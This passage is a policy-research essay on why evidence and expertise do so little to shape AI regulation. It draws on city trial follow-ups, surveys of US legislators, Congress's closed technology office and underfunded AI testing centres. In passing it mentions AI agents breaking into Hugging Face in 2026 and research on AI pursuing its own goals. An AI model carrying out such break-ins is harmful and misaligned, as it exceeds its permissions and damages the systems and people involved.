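*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) looks at governments that already had evidence from their own trials. It follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on small changes to their communications. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a clearer letter about an unpaid bill and sent the rest its usual letter or none. On average, the new versions increased the response the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

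It is hard to imagine easier conditions for using research. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and political leaders had approved them before the trial. Yet the cities kept using the tested version in only 27% of cases. DellaVigna and colleagues compared the trials to see which ones lasted:

| Feature of the trial | Share the city kept using |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
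| It did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| The city's contact person had left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city had to set up a new communication | 12% |
| The city changed a communication it already sent | 67% |

The last two rows show by far the largest gap, 55 points, where researchers and behavioural specialists had predicted 11. The gap hardly changed when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, or looked only at online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, somebody only has to change the wording, but a new letter requires someone to decide to send it and someone to be responsible for it. Cities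 that had tested a new letter mostly sent nothing at all after the trial.

Forgetting does not seem to explain why cities fail to act on their results. Of 15 city contacts who talked about their results years later, 14 remembered them correctly. City employees who had found a positive effect and not acted on it said it would help most if their leaders made it a priority. They ranked stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

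This is the best available comparison of strong evidence with ease of adoption, and ease clearly mattered more. However, although the trials were randomised, whether a city already had a letter was not, so cities that had one may have cared more about its subject to begin with. The strength of the evidence may also matter more than it seems. Cities kept large improvements about twice as often as small ones, and although this gap was not statistically significant, it could still be real because there were only 73 trials.

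DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed the Brazilian data. Evidence seemed more likely to persuade municipalities that already sent some kind of tax letter than those that didn't, although another model could explain the pattern.

### How officials judge a study

Stronger evidence may have so little effect on what governments keep doing because officials can't tell strong evidence from weak. Hjort and colleagues tested this in another experiment, with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors. They asked the officials how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, then offered them the result of a study in exchange for tickets to a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials wanted the result enough to give up tickets worth about $36 on average.

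The officials changed their estimates after seeing a result, and changed them more for a large study than for a small one. Whether the study came from the United States or a poorer country made no difference. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

The officials still paid less attention to sample size than they should have. In a simple model of rational learning, a person gives a new study a weight π and their earlier belief a weight 1 − π. If a study's precision depends only on its number of participants, the ratio π/(1 − π) should rise in proportion to that number. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so its ratio should have been 10.9 times as large, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as large. For two American studies, the ratio should have been 37.9 times as large but was 5.4 times as large.

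Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found something similar in experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. Vivalt, in *Variance neglect*, describes this as not adequately considering an estimate's variance. Someone who does this would react in much the same way to an estimated effect of 9% to 11% as to one of −10% to 30%, because both ranges are centered on 10%.

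Vivalt and Coville also found that people changed their minds more after good news than after bad. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in Brazil and didn't find it, though their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. The two teams asked different people about different programmes, so both findings may be right. Policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiments also started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers, even though they said they knew less about them.

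For AI safety, neglecting uncertainty is the more worrying habit. Many findings about frontier models come from a few tests of one system, and researchers attach many warnings to them. An official may remember the headline number but not the warnings. That could lead to a rule based on a fluke, or equally to the official dismissing a real danger because one small test found nothing.

### From reminder letters to AI rules

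Together, the experiments show that information can change what officials look at, what they publicly support, how they word their bills and, in Brazil, what local governments do. None measured whether a contested bill became law. That would be very hard, because an experimenter can brief hundreds of legislators at random but gets only one result for each bill.

Findings about mayors are hard to extend to national legislators. Hjort and colleagues chose Brazil partly because its mayors personally control much of local policy, so a mayor who believes the evidence can have the letters sent. A US senator who believes a briefing on frontier AI still has to get past many veto points, so even a persuasive briefing may not change policy.

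Reminder letters also have no organised opponents, and they bring in money. A rule that makes AI companies delay a release or open their records to auditors costs some very rich firms a great deal, and they will brief the same offices. In the experiments described here, legislators heard one side. Camp and colleagues came closest to testing a real dispute, because business groups opposed one of their veterans' bills, on paid time off for Veterans Day. A better test for AI would randomly assign staffers to receive a safety briefing, an industry briefing or both. The safety briefing might well have less effect on staffers who also read the industry one.

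The experiments in which lobbyists' information changed nothing mostly tested a fact sheet, and the lobbyists were a campaigner, a college employee and the head of a trade association. A large AI company can also hire professionals who have known the members for years, pay for advertising and give to campaigns. The experiments didn't test how well those methods work, so it would be wrong to take comfort from the results.

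Zelizer's finding that briefings divided legislators is probably more relevant to AI than his average result. Most legislators were at least sympathetic to the people who would benefit from the veterans' bills. But where a party or its donors already oppose regulation, more research may strengthen support among those who favour a rule without persuading its opponents.

The lesson about existing routines may transfer better, since offices of every kind have them. An agency that already has testing agreements with developers could add a question about safeguards more easily than Congress could set up a licensing office. By the same reasoning, a purchasing form that already includes security questions for vendors would be a good place to add one about AI safety tests. No one has tested this for AI, and the cities' letters differ greatly from both examples.

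The failure of Senator Budd's letter is a reason not to rely too heavily on the evidence from US cities, which suggests that a request to resume a recent routine should have been among the easiest to grant. The city employees said that someone in charge has to want it done, and that may be true here as well.

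## What officials and staff say in surveys and interviews

Field experiments show what officials do after somebody sends them something, but reveal little about what the officials wanted beforehand or what they think is stopping them. To find out, several groups of researchers have asked officials about AI. The answers should be interpreted with some care, because people often don't know why they act as they do, and politicians have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

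### Support for regulating AI

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues followed up on Schiff and Schiff's email experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey on AI. By early 2022, 129 of them, in 44 states, had answered (about 2%). Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) wanted careful management of AI, though few legislators would probably say otherwise.

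Specific laws got less support. The most popular was a privacy law, with 64%, followed by a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with 45%. So at least a fifth of respondents wanted regulation to start at once but did not support the risk assessment law.

The main problem with these figures is that 98% of the legislators asked didn't answer. Those who did probably care more about AI than most legislators, and may be keener to regulate it. Nobody from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part. The survey is more useful for comparing the parties, since respondents from both were probably unusually interested in AI.

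*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to elected county, city and township officials. The first, in spring 2022, had 524 responses, and the second, in May and June 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, had 504. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. In 2022, respondents split almost evenly on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad, but a year later 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good.

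Before-and-after measurements like these could help test Kingdon's theory against Tsebelis's. They suggest that a big event can change what officials want as well as what they pay attention to, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. But the officials in this survey are not veto players on frontier AI. A county commissioner can support a national rule without having to vote on it or face the companies that oppose it.

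The wording also makes it hard to tell how much of this support was for safety rules. Across both waves, 72% thought the country would benefit from regulation ensuring that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Someone worried only about biased hiring software and someone worried only about biological weapons could both agree with that.

The most recent answers in the two surveys date from mid-2023. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement between the parties has narrowed since 2022, and they point to public opinion data showing a growing partisan divide on AI governance. The surveys show which kinds of question divided the parties, but they are too old to quote as the views of officials in late 2026.

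### Party differences over what government should do

In the state survey, legislators from both parties were similarly worried about AI. They disagreed more about formal regulation and about police and military use of AI. In the table, hard governance means formal regulation by government, and soft governance means lighter oversight, such as notice, disclosure or voluntary standards.

| Answer in the survey of state legislators | Democrats | Republicans |
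|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer hard governance | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer soft governance | 33% | 53% |
| Police use of AI has more risks than benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons have more risks than benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Self-driving vehicles have more risks than benefits | 28% | 31% |

Another 8% of Republicans preferred to let the industry regulate itself. In a separate survey, Hatz and colleagues found much the same pattern among local officials. The parties had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, but Democrats supported more of the proposed policies.

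The most awkward result for AI safety proposals is that Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Many of these Republicans may have seen this as bigger government, although researchers often treat hiring technical staff as a neutral first step that can come before any argument about rules. The objection can be overcome, since the House Science Committee advanced a bill to fund the federal testing centre in 2026, but sponsors shouldn't assume that such a measure is uncontroversial.

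The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The differences over hard governance, policing and weapons are large enough to take seriously. But where Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference, as on risk assessments, the survey may have been too small to detect a moderate one.

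The sample also overrepresented Republicans, who made up 65% of it but 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for this would raise the overall share who preferred hard governance only slightly, from about 48% to 51%.

Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans and Democrats differed most on private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and a gap of one is large.) Republicans also gave more weight to members of the public, while Democrats gave more to the federal government, international bodies and academics.

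On AI policy in general, Democrats on average ranked academics second and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions, and third on security and economic competitiveness. This suggests that a researcher will get a fairer hearing from both parties on a specific question than as a general authority on AI. However, academics ran the survey, and some respondents may have ranked them higher out of politeness. Legislators who say they would listen to academics may also ignore what academics send them, as some did with the one-page research report in Camp and colleagues' experiments.

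Congressional staff seem to trust in-house experts more than outside ones. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes a study of this in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). Staffers from both parties trusted the work of Congress's nonpartisan support agencies, such as the Congressional Research Service. Even the most ideological staffers trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. This fits Camp and colleagues' experiment, in which the caucus staffer had more success than the campaigner.

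### What officials say gets in their way

Many officials say they lack good information. The Brennan Center for Justice also reports a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, in which 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important" but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Some of the rest may have been fairly satisfied. Among the local officials, 52% told Hatz and colleagues that they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most of these officials didn't expect to face such decisions soon.

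The same complaint comes up in many policy fields. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies, mostly on health, and counts the obstacles they reported. The most common was poor access to research (63 studies), followed by problems with the clarity, relevance or reliability of the findings (54), bad timing or a lack of opportunity (42), policymakers' research skills (26) and cost (25). Collaboration helped in 49 studies, and good relationships with policymakers helped in 39. Only three studies listed lobby groups or vested interests as a barrier.

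Lobbying may matter more than this count suggests, because the number of studies that mention an obstacle is a poor guide to how often it decided the outcome. Most of the studies reported what people perceived or remembered, and only 11 reported direct observation of how policymakers used evidence. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and officials who are asked why they don't use research will mostly give answers about research.

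Officials may also name practical obstacles before political ones. An official loses nothing by saying that a report came too late or was hard to follow, but admitting that the party leadership or a donor would object is riskier, even in an anonymous interview. The US cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied are a useful check on such answers. Those cities had run the trials themselves, so poor access to research can't explain why they usually failed to adopt what worked.

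For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of Congress and their staff about why none of the about 150 AI bills introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress had become law. Many interviewees first said that this Congress had hardly passed anything at all. Further questions brought out more political reasons: party polarisation, tight control by the leadership, fear of falling behind China, and a preference for research funding and voluntary guidelines over binding rules.

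Several interviewees emphasized the industry's power. One staffer said that bills "do not usually pass the Congress over the wishes of major actors". A Senate policy adviser thought industry's support or opposition was perhaps the most important factor. A former Senate staffer thought doing nothing suited the companies, but people in the industry told the same researchers they wanted clear federal standards. Both may be right, since a company can want one national standard instead of fifty state ones and still prefer no standard to a strict one.

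Interviewees also described little urgency. One staffer said Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem", which is close to Birkland's account of focusing events. These interviews took place well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so some offices may think differently now.

Carvão and colleagues reject the common idea that nobody in Congress understands AI. Staff described briefings from agencies, companies and a House task force on AI, and help from Congress's own research service. If Carvão and colleagues are right, another general explainer would do little for these offices, though it might still help a county official. But people who agree to an interview about AI policy probably know more about it than their colleagues.

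The researchers also had a point of view. Carvão is a former IBM executive who now advises technology start-ups, and the paper uses the interviews to argue for a partnership between government and industry. That is a reason for some caution about its finding that the two sides agree on more than they realise. The staffers' complaints about the industry's influence are less likely to reflect that bias.

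According to these interviews, Republican offices had come to prefer the word "guardrails" to "safety". Staff disagreed about the federal testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. One wanted Congress to authorise it fully by law and thought it needed more resources, while another was "not convinced" that its work was good enough. Others thought it was doing its existing job well but hesitated to expand its role, partly because they doubted that one central body should oversee AI in fields such as healthcare. A proposal to widen the centre's powers has to answer that doubt, which praise for its technical skill would not address.

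*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compared what officials in North Carolina said with what they produced. The two Sanskrit terms in the title stand for formal rules and for what those rules deliver to people. The researchers interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI, five before it published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four others afterwards. They also checked which promises in the state's official documents were binding.

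Council members often talked about authority and capacity. The council could only advise. The executive branch could order agencies to list the AI systems they used, but letting residents sue the state over such a system would require a law. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one member said. The same member said the state had paced some commitments to match its staffing because the people who would carry them out were already overwhelmed.

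The documents are largely consistent with this account. North Carolina's agencies already have to list their AI systems, set up oversight teams and notify people whom AI may affect, but by its own terms, the policy creates no enforceable right. Each of the roadmap's 25 recommendations has an owner and a date. But Gaikwad and colleagues found no mention of a law, budget line or agency rule that would give an affected person a right to challenge a decision involving the state's own AI systems.

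Lack of capacity is another reasonable explanation, but Gaikwad and colleagues don't treat it as the only one. One council member heard more from vendors than from constituents. Another said no activists or community voices had taken part. The next year should help distinguish between the explanations, because the roadmap recommends a March 2027 deadline for telling people when AI plays a part in decisions about their benefits. If the money and staff arrive but the protections are still missing, lack of capacity was not the main obstacle.

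Nine interviews about one state's plan can't show how common any of this is. Because the researchers interviewed different people before and after the roadmap came out, the study also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Its strength is that they could check the officials' explanations against binding documents, which most interview studies don't do.

### Measures that experts want but do not expect

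An official may think a measure is a good idea but not work on it because it seems hopeless. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to ask European experts what they wanted and, separately, what they expected. A Policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out the range of expert opinion on a policy question. The researchers invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

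In the first round, 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have strong global institutions or treaties for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict ever larger AI models over safety concerns, but 82% rated this as unlikely or neutral. Respondents also rated citizens' panels on AI as more desirable than likely. Most (81%) expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up.

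In the second round, respondents considered what would keep European AI rules from going out of date. Money and staff for enforcement ranked highest, with 84% calling them important. Only 61% said the same of a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology, although lawmakers had worked hard to find one. Relying on industry self-regulation had almost no support.

Only five policymakers answered in each round, along with at most two people from industry. Most of the rest were academics or worked for think tanks and other non-profits, so the results reflect the views of people who advise European officials more than those of the officials. The first round had 22 respondents, so the 28% who expected strong global institutions were about six people.

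Advisers who think a measure has no chance may never draft it, so no text will be ready when a policy window opens. But their pessimism may also be accurate. Ojanen and colleagues note that, since the survey, governments have not placed concrete restrictions on large models for safety reasons.

### Which risks committees and researchers write about

Official documents avoid some of the problems of interviews because they don't depend on an official's memory or frankness. Many US states have set up committees to study AI and recommend policies, and 18 of these had published reports when *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared them with research. The comparison was meant for specialists in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and how computers affect them. To represent the research, the paper used a database of more than 700 AI risks from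 65 documents, which also covers AI ethics and technology governance.

| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI works less well for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Nobody can see or explain how a system works | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
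| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Committees and researchers paid similar attention to discrimination and false information. They differed most on the risks central to frontier AI safety. Three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI that pursues its own goals. Weiss's test is whether research has entered officials' vocabulary. Work on bias and transparency had met that test in the states by about 2025, but work on loss of control had not.

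Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The research documents were in the database because they were written to classify AI's risks, while the committees also had to cover jobs, schools and state services, some of them in reports of only a few pages. A state committee may also have left weapons to the federal government. So the low figures don't prove that committee members considered these risks and dismissed them. Nearly all the reports also came out between 2023 and 2025, before the AI break-ins of 2026.

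The choice of witnesses may explain part of the difference. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found that industry, government and academia had the most influence on most of the committees. They also found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, as might be expected given that the committees' aims often included economic growth. But the study didn't test whether committees with more industry witnesses wrote more positive reports.

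Many of the committees' own recommendations also weren't actionable. The committees called for protection against "misuse" or checks on "high-risk" systems without defining those terms, and often their main proposal was to gather more data or set up another committee. Georgia's committee urged the state to keep monitoring and updating its laws but didn't say which laws to change or how, so a legislator would still have to work out what the bill should say.

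## Staff, budgets and expertise inside legislatures and agencies

Turning a vague recommendation into a bill takes people who know both the subject and how laws work. State capacity is the staff, skills, budget and legal powers a government has for making and enforcing a rule. Budgets, staff counts and job adverts are a useful check on what officials say in interviews, because they show what a government was willing to pay for.

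### The technology office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Transformer puts its output at about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee chairs asked for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the results. The committee that asked for a study got the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the chairs' requests helped make the reports salient, and the balanced board helped make them legitimate, since neither party could easily dismiss a report as the other side's work.

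The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 wanted a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA closed on 29 September 1995. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's parting account of itself, argued that the other agencies did different work. The research service answered legislators' questions quickly, and what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly evaluated existing programmes, while the OTA did longer and more technical studies. The OTA was not a neutral judge of its own value, but Congress did later start to rebuild this kind of work elsewhere.

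The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes the pilot technology assessments that the GAO ran from 2002 at Congress's direction. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that this was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. A study that Congress commissioned recommended strengthening the GAO and the research service. It did not evaluate reviving the OTA, because Congress was already building up the GAO, so its advice is not evidence against a revival.

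The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Kosar and Zach Graves argued for a successor in R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), and Graves now thinks one would cost closer to $100 million a year. Congress stopped funding the OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so reviving it would require funding but not a new law. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI for the German parliament six months after ChatGPT launched.

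### Staff and pay in Congress

Besides cutting the OTA, Congress cut the research service by 29% and the GAO by 41% between 1985 and about 2017, according to R Street. House committees ended up with 50% fewer employees and Senate committees with 20% fewer. The House Science Committee, which handled the 2026 bill on the federal testing centre, lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023).

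These figures show a long decline, but they are too old to show how many AI specialists the committees employ in late 2026. A smaller staff does not necessarily know less about AI, and the staffers whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed described plenty of briefings. Samuel Hammond, however, sees a general shortage of technical talent in Congress, "especially on the right".

A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject Congress votes on and also deal with constituents. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* drew on more than 140 people, including former members, staffers, scientists and lobbyists. It concluded that Congress gets an enormous amount of advice but doesn't have the staff to absorb it, and that offices can't afford to recruit and keep enough experienced people.

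Companies are well placed to supply the expertise that legislatures and agencies lack. Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in total. These companies can also offer technical experts salaries and shares that Congress could not match.

The pay gap probably matters less for Congress than for an agency that tests models. A committee needs someone who can tell whether a bill's definition of a frontier model makes sense, and many people who couldn't earn millions at an AI company can do that. Kosar similarly doesn't expect a congressional office to attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator.

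### Fellows paid by someone else

Fellowships let an office borrow an expert, typically for about a year, at little or no cost. An outside organisation raises money from foundations, scientific societies or companies, recruits people with technical backgrounds and helps each of them find an office. The fellow works under the office's direction and leaves when the fellowship ends, unless the office wants to hire them and has the money to do so.

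The main programmes differ in whom they recruit and where they send them:

- TechCongress places technologists in members' offices.
- The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and in federal agencies.
- The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and partner scientific societies pay for many of them.
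- The Foundation for American Innovation mostly trains people who already have government jobs. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

People who worked with fellows told the Belfer Center's researchers that the fellows were good translators, "reality checkers" and teachers. On an AI bill, a fellow might explain a company's test results to colleagues, or notice that a reporting deadline leaves too little time to investigate an incident properly.

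Critics say these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow could help write rules for a company that funds the programme, or for one where they hope to work next. Kosar replies that privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise that it "can just hire".

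Congress could remove the funder's influence by paying fellows from its own budget, but fellows, like permanent staff, would still be attracted by later jobs in industry. It would be more useful to know whether offices with fellows write different bills from similar offices without them. A programme with more good applicants than places could test this by assigning some places at random.

Fellows also take their knowledge with them when they leave. In DellaVigna and colleagues' study, cities kept more of the tested changes if their contact person still worked there. This difference may have other causes, but it is a reason to prefer permanent hires.

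### A testing centre with more tasks than money

The federal testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned it into a "pro-innovation" centre called CAISI (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). It became CAISSI after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

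The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre seventeen tasks, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. They include testing American and foreign models, developing standards and bringing AI experts into government. The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 what this work would cost in staff, computing power and contracts. The table compares its estimates with what the centre has and what politicians have proposed.

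| Annual amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus a share of a two-year government loan |
| $20 million | The level in the House Science Committee's bill |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing all seventeen tasks |
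| $100 million | An amendment to the House bill that its sponsor withdrew |

IFP wants a bigger centre and based its estimates partly on talks with organisations that test AI, so the $84 million figure may be somewhat high. But the centre has less money than even the minimal version would need.

The House bill would not close the gap by itself, because it would only authorise the money and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered two amendments, one for $100 million and one to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, according to Roll Call, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chair also wanted more money, but not in a form that might endanger the bill. The committee then passed the bill unanimously.

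The president's request, set out in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, includes an additional $16 million that would pay for 34 posts, most of them technical, along with contracts and equipment. NIST expects the centre to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029, it expects five reports a year without the increase and twelve with it, which is still only about one a month.

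The request is also part of a budget that would cut NIST as a whole. NIST's funding would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million, not counting projects requested by individual members of Congress, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST told its advisers that it had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025, mostly people who had accepted offers to leave or recent hires still on probation.

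The centre has also lost leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over the job in addition to his existing one (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could soften findings about AI companies, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. The White House would have trouble doing the testing itself. Its science and technology office had 24 full-time posts in 2025 and a budget of $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

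When Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had a duty to help defend the country's critical infrastructure but no power to demand access to the model. Anthropic feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws around the world, yet IFP reports that weeks later the agency still had no access. Extra staff would not have solved this, but with a legal right to examine such models, the agency would not have had to wait for someone to share one.

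### How the UK hires its testers

The British AI Security Institute can't compel companies either, but it got access to Mythos and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. No other government body outside the United States had access, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, though companies don't tell it how they train their models. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*.

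The British government made two exceptions to its usual rules to build this team. One is an exemption from the normal limits on civil service pay. Technical staff get a standard base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes as an ordinary part of their pay. An advert for research scientists from the AI Security Institute gives these figures:

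| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles the base salary.

The other exception concerns hiring. British departments normally have to fill jobs through open competition, but AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after they apply. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the regulator let the institute appoint a few people without open competition, as long as the roles met set conditions and candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. The regulator monitored the results, raised the number allowed, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.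 Records from the Civil Service Commission (2025) show that many of these appointments last 24 months, so the institute may have to keep replacing people who were hard to recruit.

Even with the allowance, many staff at the AI Security Institute turned down offers worth millions to work there. The institute still has trouble with pay. Its recent job advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, offers £44,620 for someone to develop "non-standard reward approaches" and help the institute keep scarce staff.

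Funding doesn't guarantee that an agency can hire the staff it needs. Another AI unit in the same department, which builds tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). The department blamed slow recruitment. The special hiring rules may explain part of the difference between this unit and the Security Institute, although the Institute's mission also attracts people.

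The American centre, CAISI, has some similar freedoms. It recruited technical staff under a direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal process when there is a "severe shortage of candidates". Pay is harder to fix. Most of the technical posts in the 2027 request pay $143,913 or $169,279, but IFP thinks the centre needs an average of about $195,000, with more for senior researchers. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

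British technical staff below senior level can earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, which the ordinary American federal pay scale can nearly match. The UK has built a team of more than 100 technical staff on these salaries. AI companies may pay less in London than in San Francisco, which would make the British offer more attractive. Still, the federal pay limit is unlikely to be the main reason the American centre is so much smaller.

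### Whether expertise is the main limit

A lack of expertise may not be the main limit on governments' AI policy, though many people who want better policy say it is. If it were, governments that knew they were short of experts should be trying hard to get more, and Congress mostly isn't. Kosar points out that Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes, and that their cost is a tiny share of federal spending.

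Few members of Congress want to vote for more staff, because voters often think Congress already has too many. The Belfer Center adds that party leaders may not want stronger committees, which could reduce the leaders' authority. A new technology committee would take subjects away from existing committees, and the Brennan Center expects those committees to resist.

The testing centre is a clearer case because people in both branches of government had agreed that it needed more resources. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration could have provided them without waiting for Congress. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Moving about 1% of that account, or $11 million, would have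 raised the centre's funding from about $15 million to the $26 million that IFP's minimal version needs. Other NIST programmes would have lost that money, but the president already wanted to cut them. In November ABC News was still reporting a budget of $10 million for the centre.

Nor can a lack of experts explain why the centre stopped publishing reports that its staff had already written.

Once a government decides to act, it still needs expertise and the money to use it. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because testers who spend little on computing power may miss what it can do (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An underfunded centre could therefore lead officials to underestimate a model's risks.

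Information can also change what politicians want. Rishi Sunak, who was then the British prime minister, traces the origins of the UK's AI Safety Institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of three AI companies told him how fast the technology was moving. He announced the institute that November. He had the authority to act on what he heard, which no single American legislator has.

A recommendation that gives the American centre an eighteenth task should at least specify how many staff the task needs, what they would cost and which budget would cover them. It also needs a sponsor with a reason to spend political effort on a testing office, when even Obernolte, who thought the centre needed five times what his bill offered, withdrew his own amendment.

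## Weak evidence, immature tests and hard definitions

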